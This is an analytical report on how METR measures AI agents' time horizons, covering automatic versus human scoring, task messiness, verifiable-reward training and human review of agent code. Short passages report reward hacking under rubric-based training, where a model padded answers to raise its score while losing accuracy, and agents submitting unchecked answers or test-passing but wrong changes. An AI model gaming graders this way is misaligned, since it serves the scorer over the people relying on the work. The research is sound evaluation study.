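The case for automatic scoring is weakest for the long tasks that suites most need. TH1.1 has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to measure the leading agents reliably. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the success criteria for realistic, difficult tasks are "often complex enough to require manual grading".

METR's early call gives the example of a research task in which an agent has to answer a question from a collection of documents. A short, unambiguous answer is simple to score, but METR warned that it might be difficult to make the task hard enough without also making the scoring subjective. Lee points out that when a project lasts weeks or months, people may disagree about whether the work was done well even after it is finished, and that they already have trouble judging human employees on such projects.

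An evaluator who requires automatic scoring can still build longer tasks, but only ones that a program can check. The suite would then measure longer horizons on work that looks less and less like ordinary long projects. Human scoring would allow a wider range of tasks, but with few tasks and expensive reviewers, the horizon estimates would be less precise.

Hand scoring is also easiest to organize for long tasks, because a suite can include only a few of them. In September 2025, Rein mentioned new tasks scored by language models or by "more manual review" as options for extending METR's suite. METR has since begun to use human scoring alongside its automatically scored tasks. Its November 2026 update included more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI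 evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results.

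## What kinds of work the requirement keeps out

METR's researchers could not have used a program to check whether the evaluations that models designed for the November update would be useful, and TH1 and TH1.1 contain no task like this. Requiring automatic scoring makes it hard to include work whose quality is a matter of judgment, work with no stated end or format, and work that depends on other people. A single project often has all three features.

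### Quality that takes judgment

Documentation is a common example of work that the requirement keeps out. A program can check that a software manual mentions every function, that its links work and that its code examples run. Checking whether a new user would understand the manual is much harder. The manual could pass every test while explaining the obvious at length and leaving out a setting that most users get wrong. Someone who works in user support would soon notice the omission.

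Comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for each other, are an extreme case. The computer ignores them when it runs the code, so a set of tests gives the same result whether the comments are good, misleading or missing. Kwa and colleagues' trial with METR's own code included the job of writing simple comments in 10 Python files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93, and three AI models failed at it in all of their roughly 30 runs. Those models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but METR would still need someone to read the comments to score them.

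An evaluator could try to measure a manual's clarity, for instance by giving it to ten new users and counting how many can then install the software. This is a sensible test, but each run takes up ten people's time. The task would meet METR's definition of automatic scoring if language models were the readers. However, a model that learned about the software in training might succeed with a bad manual, and it might not be confused by passages that would confuse a person.

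The requirement also keeps out work whose results nobody can judge soon enough. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of work whose success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm". If an agent proposes a project that takes a team a year, nobody knows the outcome until the year is over. Even then, a good choice may have failed through bad luck, and nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have produced. An evaluator who wants a score this month has to ask experienced researchers what they think of the proposal, so the score is their forecast of the outcome.

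An evaluator could describe a field as it stood in 2015, ask a model which of several ideas to pursue, and have a program compare the answer with what happened. This would not test the model's judgment if it was trained on later papers, because those papers show which idea won.

In the interview with AXRP, Rein said that code cannot easily judge summaries or fiction. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested measuring what people choose, such as how often they download fiction written by AI or prefer an AI therapist to a human one. A program can count downloads, but they take time to accumulate and also depend on things like price and publicity. Filan himself raised another problem, that software developers in an earlier METR study were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them. People might therefore keep using a tool that does them little good.

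### Work with no stated end

Automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take. According to Kwa and colleagues, these limits tend to make tasks less open-ended and reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Even the RE-Bench tasks, which leave the method open, have fixed goals, whereas much ordinary work includes choosing the goal.

Suppose a company asks an engineer for a good chatbot to answer its customers' questions. The engineer has to decide what "good" means for these customers, which language model to start from, and when the chatbot is ready. RE-Bench's chatbot task shows what such a request can turn into when a program has to score the result:

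1. The task writer fixes the product. The agent has to fine-tune GPT-2 small, so it no longer chooses a model or considers whether a searchable help page would serve the customers better.
2. The task writer replaces the customers with a small language model, Llama, which compares the chatbot's answers with those of other models. Nobody checks whether an answer would solve a customer's problem, and one that sounds helpful but is wrong may win.
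3. The scoring function reduces the comparisons to a single number. The chatbot's speed and running costs no longer matter, and its willingness to admit that it doesn't know something matters only if Llama happens to reward it.
4. METR sets the success threshold. The engineer had to decide when the chatbot was good enough to release, whereas the agent only has to push its score as high as it can.

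The rewritten task is still difficult and tests a valuable skill, since fine-tuning a language model well takes expertise. But the task writer has already made most of the decisions the engineer would otherwise have had to make.

Adding checks can recover some of what is lost when a task is rewritten. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a task to train a good small model. An agent could reach the required accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which would be useless in practice. A time limit in the scoring function would catch this, but if the instructions mention the limit, the agent no longer has to realize that speed matters.

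If the instructions leave out the limit, the task tests the agent's judgment, but it starts to resemble the SWE-bench Verified problems whose tests are too strict. A hidden requirement is fair only if a competent person could infer it from the purpose of the task. An engineer could infer that a chatbot should answer within seconds, but not that a function must be named get_annotation.

### Work with other people

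No task in TH1 requires an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with real software engineering and machine learning research, which involve communicating and coordinating with managers, engineers and researchers.

Suppose a client asks a software firm for a page of sales charts. After two conversations, the programmer learns that the client needs a weekly list of late deliveries instead. The programmer then has to persuade a colleague in another department to share the delivery data and warn a manager that the work will take longer than planned. A program can easily check the finished list against the data. But to write the scoring function, the task writer has to know that the client needs this list, and if the instructions ask for it, the agent can skip the conversations, which leaves only a short data-processing task.

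*Beyond Binary Correctness* (Chandwani and Gupta, 2026) describes work inside companies in similar terms. Success there depends on the goals of the business, what the user intended, and the quality of the intermediate products that an agent creates along the way, often with several tools. A scoring function that checks only the final submission would miss a confusing intermediate spreadsheet that a colleague has to work with next month. The paper's benchmark, LH-Bench, relies partly on scoring guides that draw on experts' knowledge.

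Programs can score some collaboration. A task could include a simulated colleague who has a file the agent needs, and the scoring function could check whether the agent obtained the right version. Kwa and colleagues point to TheAgentCompany as an example of a benchmark with several interacting agents in a fairly realistic setting. It is harder to score whether a real colleague would trust the agent afterwards, or whether a client would hire it again.

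### Exclusions that come from other design choices

The absence of colleagues is therefore only partly due to automatic scoring. The same is true of other ways in which METR's tasks are simpler than ordinary work. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring is one of the five, and a suite could remove much of the other four and still have a program score every task:

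| Difference from real tasks | Could a program score tasks without it? |
|---|---|
| A program determines the score | No, by definition |
| The agent does not interact with other agents | Yes, when the outcome is something like a win or a finished product |
| Resources are rarely scarce | Yes, because a program can count queries, attempts or money spent |
| Single mistakes rarely ruin the result | Yes, as in chess, where one blunder can lose the game |
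| The environment changes only when the agent acts on it | Yes, in a simulation that changes by itself |

TH1 already contains a few exceptions. In five of its tasks, the agent has to write code that withstands an adversary. Kwa and colleagues still state that no task involves other autonomous agents, presumably because they do not count a fixed program as one. They also found that newer models were much better at defeating an opposing strategy.

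In two other tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", the agent has to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each attempt to learn something about it uses up scarce resources. Both were among the hardest tasks for AI models relative to the time they take people.

According to Kwa and colleagues, METR avoided tasks that punish single mistakes partly to save money on baseliners. If a person had a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour, only 43% of eight-hour attempts would avoid one, and METR would have to pay for more than two attempts on average to get one usable time. The main exception is that an agent can ruin an HCAST task by submitting its answer too early.

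A static environment makes runs comparable. METR compares each agent's runs with human attempts that may have been made a year or more earlier. If a task used a live website, the agent and the human baseliners might face different problems, whether software or people scored the results.

METR's tasks also require little context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For instance, a software maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs and guess the cause. The maintainer also knows the code well enough to find the fault quickly, and knows whether the employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR adds that professionals draw on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

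Tasks that need context can still be scored automatically. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws on large, long-running software projects, and its human time estimates are for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues gave METR's baseliners four problems that should have taken such an engineer less than 15 minutes. The baseliners needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

METR kept context low mainly because it wanted units of work that a newcomer could reliably finish within a time limit. To time context-heavy tasks properly, it would have to hire people who already know each project. Still, part of the maintainer's job is hard to score. A program can check that the bug is gone, but choosing between a quick patch and a thorough repair requires judging what the employer needs.

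Some kinds of work are left out for reasons other than context or scoring. No TH1 task requires a mouse, and most involve only text, which AI models handle better than images. In a January note published by METR (2026), Kwa explains that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. Work that seems further out of reach is therefore less likely to enter a suite, even if a program could score it.

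These distinctions matter if agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. The gap might come from missing context, the need to work with other people or a changing environment, and replacing the suite's scoring functions with human reviewers would not remove all of it.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such features matter. They listed 16 properties that they expected to make real tasks harder than METR's and to affect how well AI agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher labeled each HCAST and RE-Bench task by which of these properties it had. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has, from 0 to 16.

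Four of the factors concern scoring and feedback:

| Factor | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not purely automatic scoring | The scoring needs a person, or the task has a rule that the scoring function does not check | The agent must not reverse-engineer a program, but nothing in the code detects it |
| Implicit generalizability required | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose, and the scoring checks for this | A trained model is accurate but takes a minute per token |
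| Non-explicit scoring description | The instructions leave out something about the scoring, so the agent is unsure what to do | The agent has to improve two qualities without knowing how much each counts |
| No provided verification mechanism | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer or score during the run | The agent has to write its own tests |

A task with a scoring function can still have the first property. The RE-Bench task with the limited set of operations is probably an example.

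Of the other 12 factors, three concern the agent's surroundings. They apply if the environment changes by itself, if an opponent exploits weak play, or if the agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes in real time. Another four concern mistakes and their consequences:

- The task depends on a resource that runs out.
- The agent cannot easily return to the starting state.
- An early mistake is likely to lower the best possible score for good. The raters had to judge whether a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of making such a mistake in the first half of the work.
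- It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect. In one example, the agent is speeding up a computer system that also slows down occasionally for unrelated reasons.

The last five factors are whether the task comes from real life without simplification, whether it has an unusual feature that makes it much harder, whether the agent has to gather new information, whether the agent has to modify itself or build a tool for itself, and whether the agent has to permanently improve its own abilities.

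METR's tasks were quite tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that a task such as "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

For each additional point of messiness, the success rate on HCAST tasks was about 8.1 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in the differences between actual and predicted success rates (R² = 0.251).

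If an agent succeeds on half of tasks of a given length, one more point of messiness would therefore reduce its success rate to about 42%. With the illustrative slope used earlier, making the tasks about one and a half times as long would have the same effect.

This relationship cannot hold for scores as high as a research paper's. Going from a score of 3.2 to 9 would lower the success rate by 47 points, from 50% to 3%, and at a score of 15 the predicted rate would be below zero. Kwa and colleagues used a straight line only as a rough way to express the size of the effect, and they had no tasks above 8 to test whether it continues.

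Kwa and colleagues read individual runs and found that, without unit tests or an answer-checking script, all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether a solution was correct. They also examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. In half of them, the agent gave up partway, then submitted either a nonsensical answer or a solution it had not checked.

Agents were also slow to look for information. In one task, the instructions told the agent that a file on the same computer explained how to use an API (a way for programs to communicate). Agents typically guessed the API's addresses first and read the file only after getting an error.

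### Progress on messier tasks

Agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on the others. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign of a plateau, or of much slower progress, on the messier tasks.

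An equal rise in percentage points does not necessarily mean that time horizons grew equally fast. On a logistic curve with the same illustrative slope, going from 10% to 50% takes about 3.7 doublings of the horizon, and going from 40% to 80% takes about three. The messier half started from a lower success rate, so its horizon could have grown somewhat faster than the other half's. The comparison rules out a large difference in progress on these tasks, but not a small one.

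Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* focuses instead on the level of performance. In the chart he reproduces, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. He argues there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result, because METR itself considers messier tasks more realistic.

The 30% reflects task length as well as messiness, because it covers tasks of all lengths and Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tend to be longer. The messier half would therefore have lower success rates even if messiness made no difference. The regression accounts for length, so it is better evidence for how much messiness matters. But Witkin is right that a horizon calculated from all the tasks together hides a real difference in difficulty.

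The analysis has several weaknesses. Only three people labeled the tasks, and some factors required much judgment. The score also weights every factor equally, so having to write one's own tests counts as much as having to improve one's own abilities permanently. And because TH1 has very few short tasks with high scores, the effects of messiness and length are difficult to separate completely.

Kwa and colleagues also caution that they chose the factors partly because they expected them to be difficult for the models of the time, which probably makes messiness look more harmful than it is. They expect adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or after their study. The newest models they tested were o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, and horizons have grown many times over since then. The penalty of 8.1 points per factor could now be larger or smaller, and factors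 that were difficult for earlier agents may no longer matter.

The largest gap in the analysis is that it cannot measure how agents perform on work that no program can score. Every task in TH1 has a scoring function, so the analysis can only compare tidier scorable tasks with messier scorable ones. Whether the similar rates of progress on these two groups answer METR's critics therefore depends on how agents perform on tasks missing from the suite.

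### A messier task that o1 found easier

In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues made one HCAST task messier. The original task gives the agent nested folders of research papers and asks a question about one of the papers, such as "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" (the correct answer is four).

For the messier version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files uninformative names such as "final" or "my_file". The question no longer mentioned the AR report and told the agent only to look in one of the resources in the main folder. Since the question and the answer stayed almost the same, the same kind of scoring function works for both versions.

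Human baseliners needed 24 minutes for the original and 53 minutes for the scrambled version, but o1 succeeded in 34% of its runs on the original and 50% on the scrambled version. With the illustrative slope, an agent that succeeds 34% of the time on a 24-minute task should succeed only about 21% of the time on a 53-minute task.

Kwa and colleagues used o1's runs to explain why it found the paper more often on the scrambled version of the task than on the original. On the original, o1 often searched the files for the exact words "AR report". The paper was called the "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed. On the scrambled version, o1 had no name to search for, so it looked through the files more broadly.

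The experiment covers one model and one task, with about a hundred runs across the two versions. If METR divided the runs evenly, a difference of 16 points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. Scrambling the files may therefore not have helped o1, but there is no sign of the large drop expected from the human times. The original task also contained a misleading name that led o1 into errors. Correcting "AR" to "ARA" might have made the original version easier than the scrambled one for o1, as it was for humans.

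## Training on tasks that can be checked automatically

AI developers train their models on large numbers of tasks that a program can check. Agents may therefore do better on tasks of this kind than on other work that takes people just as long. A suite that admits only automatically scorable tasks would then test agents on the kind of work their training has helped most with.

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a numerical reward for its own attempts instead of from examples written by someone else. One round works like this:

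1. The developer gives the model a task, such as a bug to fix, that comes with a checking program.
2. The model attempts the task several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program checks each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code or comparing the final answer with a known one.
4. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
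5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the goal as maximizing the expected value of 1{y = y*}, which is 1 if the model's answer y matches the correct answer y* and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

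This loop needs no human judgment, so developers can repeat it as often as their computing power allows. But the reward reflects only what the program checks. If the tests don't cover documentation, a clearly documented fix and an undocumented one earn the same reward.

### How test tasks become training tasks

A task for this kind of training needs much the same parts as a task in METR's suite. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists the parts as an instruction, an environment with a fixed starting state, a reference end state and a checking program. The program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the reference end state. METR asks its task writers for similar tests of their scoring functions.

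In his January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that developers train their models extensively in such environments. He considers it hard to build gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all, because they would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks.

Keeping test tasks private stops a model from learning the answers, but a developer can still build thousands of similar tasks. UI-Mate's developers automated task creation because writing tasks by hand is expensive. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a way to turn ordinary internet text, which has no checkable answer, into multiple-choice questions. The method added more than 450,000 useful training examples in math, code and science, meaning examples that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

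Kwa's argument does not show how large the overestimate is. Practice on checkable tasks may also make an agent better at work that no program can check. If so, its high scores would overstate its ability less, or not at all.

### Familiar tasks, familiar feedback and checks during the work

Agents could be better at scorable work for several reasons, and they affect time horizons differently.

Several experiments have found that training produces larger gains when the test tasks resemble the training tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalization, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on geometry problems by 31 percentage points when they resembled the training problems and by 8 points when they did not. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents. Their scores rose by 0.63 on new kinds of optimization problem, but by only 0.24 and 0.16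 on two groups of problems that changed the structure of the decision or limited how much the agent could probe its environment.

Training an agent in one environment can make it worse in another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most agents trained in a single environment improved somewhat in others. But a small model's score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after it was trained in BabyAI, a simple simulated world.

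More varied and realistic training seems to carry over better to other tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. Its pass rate rose on six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the training data. One of the six contains software projects that take several hours, longer than anything in the training set. The researchers concluded that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. The results are good evidence that skills transfer to longer tasks, but all six benchmarks measure pass rates, so the experiment could not show whether the code also became easier to maintain.

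Another possible reason is the kind of feedback models get in training. A model trained only on feedback from automatic checks may learn to do what a program can verify and neglect the rest. This would help it on automatically scorable tasks even in an unfamiliar field, so an evaluator could not remove the advantage by setting tasks in new subjects.

The last reason would apply even without special training. An agent that can run tests while it works can find and fix its mistakes before submitting. The models that Kwa and colleagues studied in 2025 often struggled without such feedback, as on the "blackbox" and "symbolic regression" tasks, though newer models may depend on it less.

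Both of those tasks have scoring functions, so a task can be scored automatically even if the agent can't check its results while working. People also work faster when they can test their results, so they take longer on tasks without such a check too. The lack of a check distorts the time horizon only if agents depend on checking more than people do.

### Transfer to work that a program cannot check

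Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, make the best-known case that skills transfer widely. They trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four tests of skills that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, from 45.7 to 53.2. Training it instead to imitate another model's solutions lowered the average to 29.0 or less.

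About 60% of the average gain across the four tests came from the conversation test, while the score for following instructions rose by less than one point. Because the researchers scored all four tests by accuracy, the result shows transfer from math to other subjects but doesn't show transfer to work that needs judgment to score. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on math preserved other skills better than imitation did, but that the gains outside math were limited.

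Bhaskar and colleagues tested models on chat and creative writing, with a language model judging the answers. Four models that other groups had trained on math averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 points across four benchmarks. Four models of similar size that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on ordinary user requests averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. But some of the math models had learned partly by imitation, which Huan and colleagues found harmful, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

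A newer experiment separates these influences better. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts (competition math, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat) and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, which was trained on human preferences and scored the whole response.

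| Training prompts and reward | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

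The math and code columns show the percentage of problems solved, and the chat columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Training on checkable math improved chat 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Chat training improved math and code about as much as math training did.

The table also helps separate the effect of the training prompts from the effect of the reward source. On math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 and 1.6 points on the two chat benchmarks. Replacing the math prompts with chat prompts while keeping the reward model added 26.9 and 13.6. The prompts mattered more than the reward source, although the reward source made a larger difference on the questions from many subjects. The researchers could not test chat prompts with a verifier because open-ended requests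 have no single correct answer, so relying on verifiers also limits what a model can practice.

Yin and colleagues also compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, which had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions. It scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the chat benchmarks, so the extra training did not seem to help with chat. But its math and code scores were also close to those of the other models. The comparison is therefore evidence of a ceiling on chat performance, though not evidence that the gap between chat and math and code widens with more training.

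Some of the advantage of chat training may reflect the original judge model's preferences. When Yin and colleagues replaced that judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ranking stayed the same, but the lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 26–31 points to 10.5–13. The models were also small and answered in a single turn. Yin and colleagues left long agent tasks to future work, so their percentages do not measure how much of a gain in time horizon would carry over to a week-long project.

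### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Developers can now train a model without a program to check its answers. They write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have a language model decide which ones an attempt meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the weight of the desirable criteria that the answer meets, plus the weight of the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight.

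For a software manual, a rubric might give three points for explaining the installation, two for a working example and one for avoiding unexplained jargon. A manual that explains the installation without unexplained jargon but has no example would earn (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

There are signs that training with rubric-based grading works for agents. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training an agent this way in a simulated customer-support department. The agent's score rose by 11.39 percentage points on new tasks from the same environment and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. *RubricEM* (2026) applies rubrics to long research reports, with a judge scoring each stage of the work. The training also helped with short search questions. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a rubric-based judge selected examples for training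 software agents, which then did better on the test set.

Developers also combine rewards from checking programs and rubric judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that predict how an agent's environment will respond, gives a rubric judge nine times the weight of a checking program. The program makes it harder for the model to exploit the judge. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one study got better results by using checking programs for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone.

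A rubric is still a weaker guide than a good test. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those from before training. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the model could raise its score by adding material.

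The quality of the judge also matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. In one experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the average chat score was 39.0 with a strong reward model and 14.8 with a weak one. Rubrics and model judges can extend training to work that needs judgment, but they may leave agents better at meeting written criteria than at producing what people want. A task suite scored by the same kind of judge would not reveal the difference.

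### What the mechanism predicts

If training on checkable tasks makes agents better mainly at such tasks, the gap between checkable and other work should widen as developers do more of this training. Even fairly strong transfer would not prevent this. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 3.3 times a year. If all of this growth came from training on checkable tasks and 70% of the doublings carried over to other work, the horizon on other work would double about 2.3 times a year, and the ratio between the two horizons would double every year.

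If agents gained a one-time advantage on scorable work and then improved equally fast on all work, the ratio between their time horizons on scorable and other work would stay constant. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 raised the possibility that agents could lag behind on "softer" goals such as documentation but improve at a similar pace. METR added that the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if model judges can replace checking programs in training.

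The timing of recent progress fits the mechanism but does not prove it. Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning on task outcomes might explain the faster growth of horizons since 2024, and that the boost might be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that AI companies concentrate on coding, which is also what METR measures. But the post also reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure of AI progress, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This is evidence against a speed-up confined to coding, but it is weaker evidence about whether progress also sped up on work that needs judgment, because the index is a composite of benchmark scores.

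If the time horizon on human-judged tasks grew as fast as the one on automatically scorable tasks while developers greatly expanded this training, that would be stronger evidence against the mechanism. An equally large gap between the two horizons in models from before this training would also point to a different cause, perhaps that work requiring judgment is harder for AI models. The most direct test would be to give copies of one base model different amounts of training on checkable tasks, then have people judge their work on long tasks without knowing which copy produced it.

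Comparing released models is less informative, because developers may also have trained them with rubrics and model judges. A small gap between those models' performance on automatically checkable tasks and on other tasks could mean that skills transfer well from the checkable tasks, or that developers trained the models directly on the others.

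## What human reviewers find when they re-score software work

Software is well suited to comparing automatic scoring with human judgment because an evaluator can apply both to the same work. A program runs the tests on an agent's change, and then someone who knows the code decides whether to accept it. A change is functionally correct if it does what the issue asks and breaks nothing else. It is mergeable if a maintainer would also take it into the project, which usually means it includes tests and documentation, follows the project's conventions and won't make the code harder to edit later. Passing the tests is evidence that a change is functionally correct, but much weaker evidence that it is mergeable.

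### Issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues ran the earliest of four such tests on METR's own code. They took five recent issues from a data analysis repository and split one in two because it described two unrelated jobs. METR's staff needed this work done anyway. Unlike the issues in SWE-bench Verified, these were not filtered for ones that a program could check.

Three models attempted each task 5 to 12 times, and the maintainers scored the results on four levels. A change got 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed small corrections before merging, 0.75 if it was mergeable with minor quibbles, and 1 if it was mergeable as it stood.

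| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8: correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
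| Issue 10 | 20 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11: write comments in 10 files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The agents did far worse than expected from the maintainers' times, and about as well as expected from the contractors' times. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes on METR's suite. With the illustrative slope used earlier, o1 should succeed on about 80% of the four timed tasks if task length is measured by the maintainers' times, and on about a third if it is measured by the contractors' times. Its average score on the four tasks was 0.43.

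Contractors' times are the right comparison because METR's horizons are also based on newcomers' times. With that comparison, human review did not find a shortfall beyond what would be expected from the automatically scored suite. Of the four tests, this is the most favorable to automatic scoring.

It is also the weakest. Each of the four tasks was timed by a single contractor, one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task, and the 113-minute attempt was not good enough to merge. The agents earned nearly all their points on two tasks. The comparison is also indirect, because nobody ran tests on the same changes to see how many would have passed.

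The contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code. One had to ask what DVC (a program for managing data files) was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

### Working code that was not ready to merge

In August 2025 METR scored the same agent runs both automatically and by human review. The tasks came from its randomized trial of experienced open-source developers, who had worked more slowly when they used AI tools. This was surprising because many of the tasks took about an hour, which was also roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. One possible explanation was that the time horizon measured only part of what the developers needed.

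METR chose 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js (a library of standard functions for JavaScript) and three from hypothesis (a testing tool for Python). Developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. The developer who resolved each issue had also written tests for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple agent setup without seeing those tests, and METR threw out runs in which the model had found the original solution online.

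One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters, such as some emoji, that consist of several codes. The developer had written 26 tests that check what the function returns for inputs such as empty text, Hindi words and emoji with different skin tones. A solution with no documentation and no tests of its own could pass all 26.

The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then reviewed 15 runs by hand, each on a different task. They judged none of them mergeable. The percentages below are the shares of runs with each kind of failure:

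| Kind of failure | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Key documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar rule violations | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

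Every run had at least three of the five kinds of failure. Apart from the first row, passing runs had about as many problems as failing runs, so METR could learn little about the rest of the work from the test result. One of the four passing runs also got the core function wrong, so it was a false pass even when judged only on functional correctness.

Four passing runs are a small sample. If half of all test-passing changes were mergeable, METR would have had a 6% chance of finding none among four. If a third were mergeable, the chance would have been 20%. The result makes it unlikely that most passing changes were ready to merge, but it can't show whether a third of them were or none were.

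Unusually difficult issues do not seem to explain the low merge rate. If the illustrative slope holds, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on about 44% of 1.3-hour tasks, and this agent passed 38%. METR concluded that the core programming was no harder than in HCAST tasks of about an hour.

This comparison uses the times of developers who knew the code, and on METR's own issues the agents had done much worse than such times predicted. The stdlib-js and hypothesis issues may have been easier for an outsider. Both projects discuss their work in public and document it thoroughly, and METR found that no issue required private knowledge.

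### Failures that are cheap to fix

Missing documentation and untidy formatting are minor faults compared with code that doesn't work. METR estimated that a person would need at least 15 minutes, and 26 on average, to make a test-passing change mergeable. The average across all 15 runs was 42 minutes. The developers had needed 1.3 hours for the whole job, so a passing change might save them about two-thirds of the work. An agent can therefore be useful even if none of its changes are mergeable as they stand.

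The saving is probably smaller in practice, because METR's staff made these rough estimates with the finished human solution in front of them, whereas a maintainer would first have to find out what was wrong. A person who has to spend 26 minutes on a task also has not fully delegated it.

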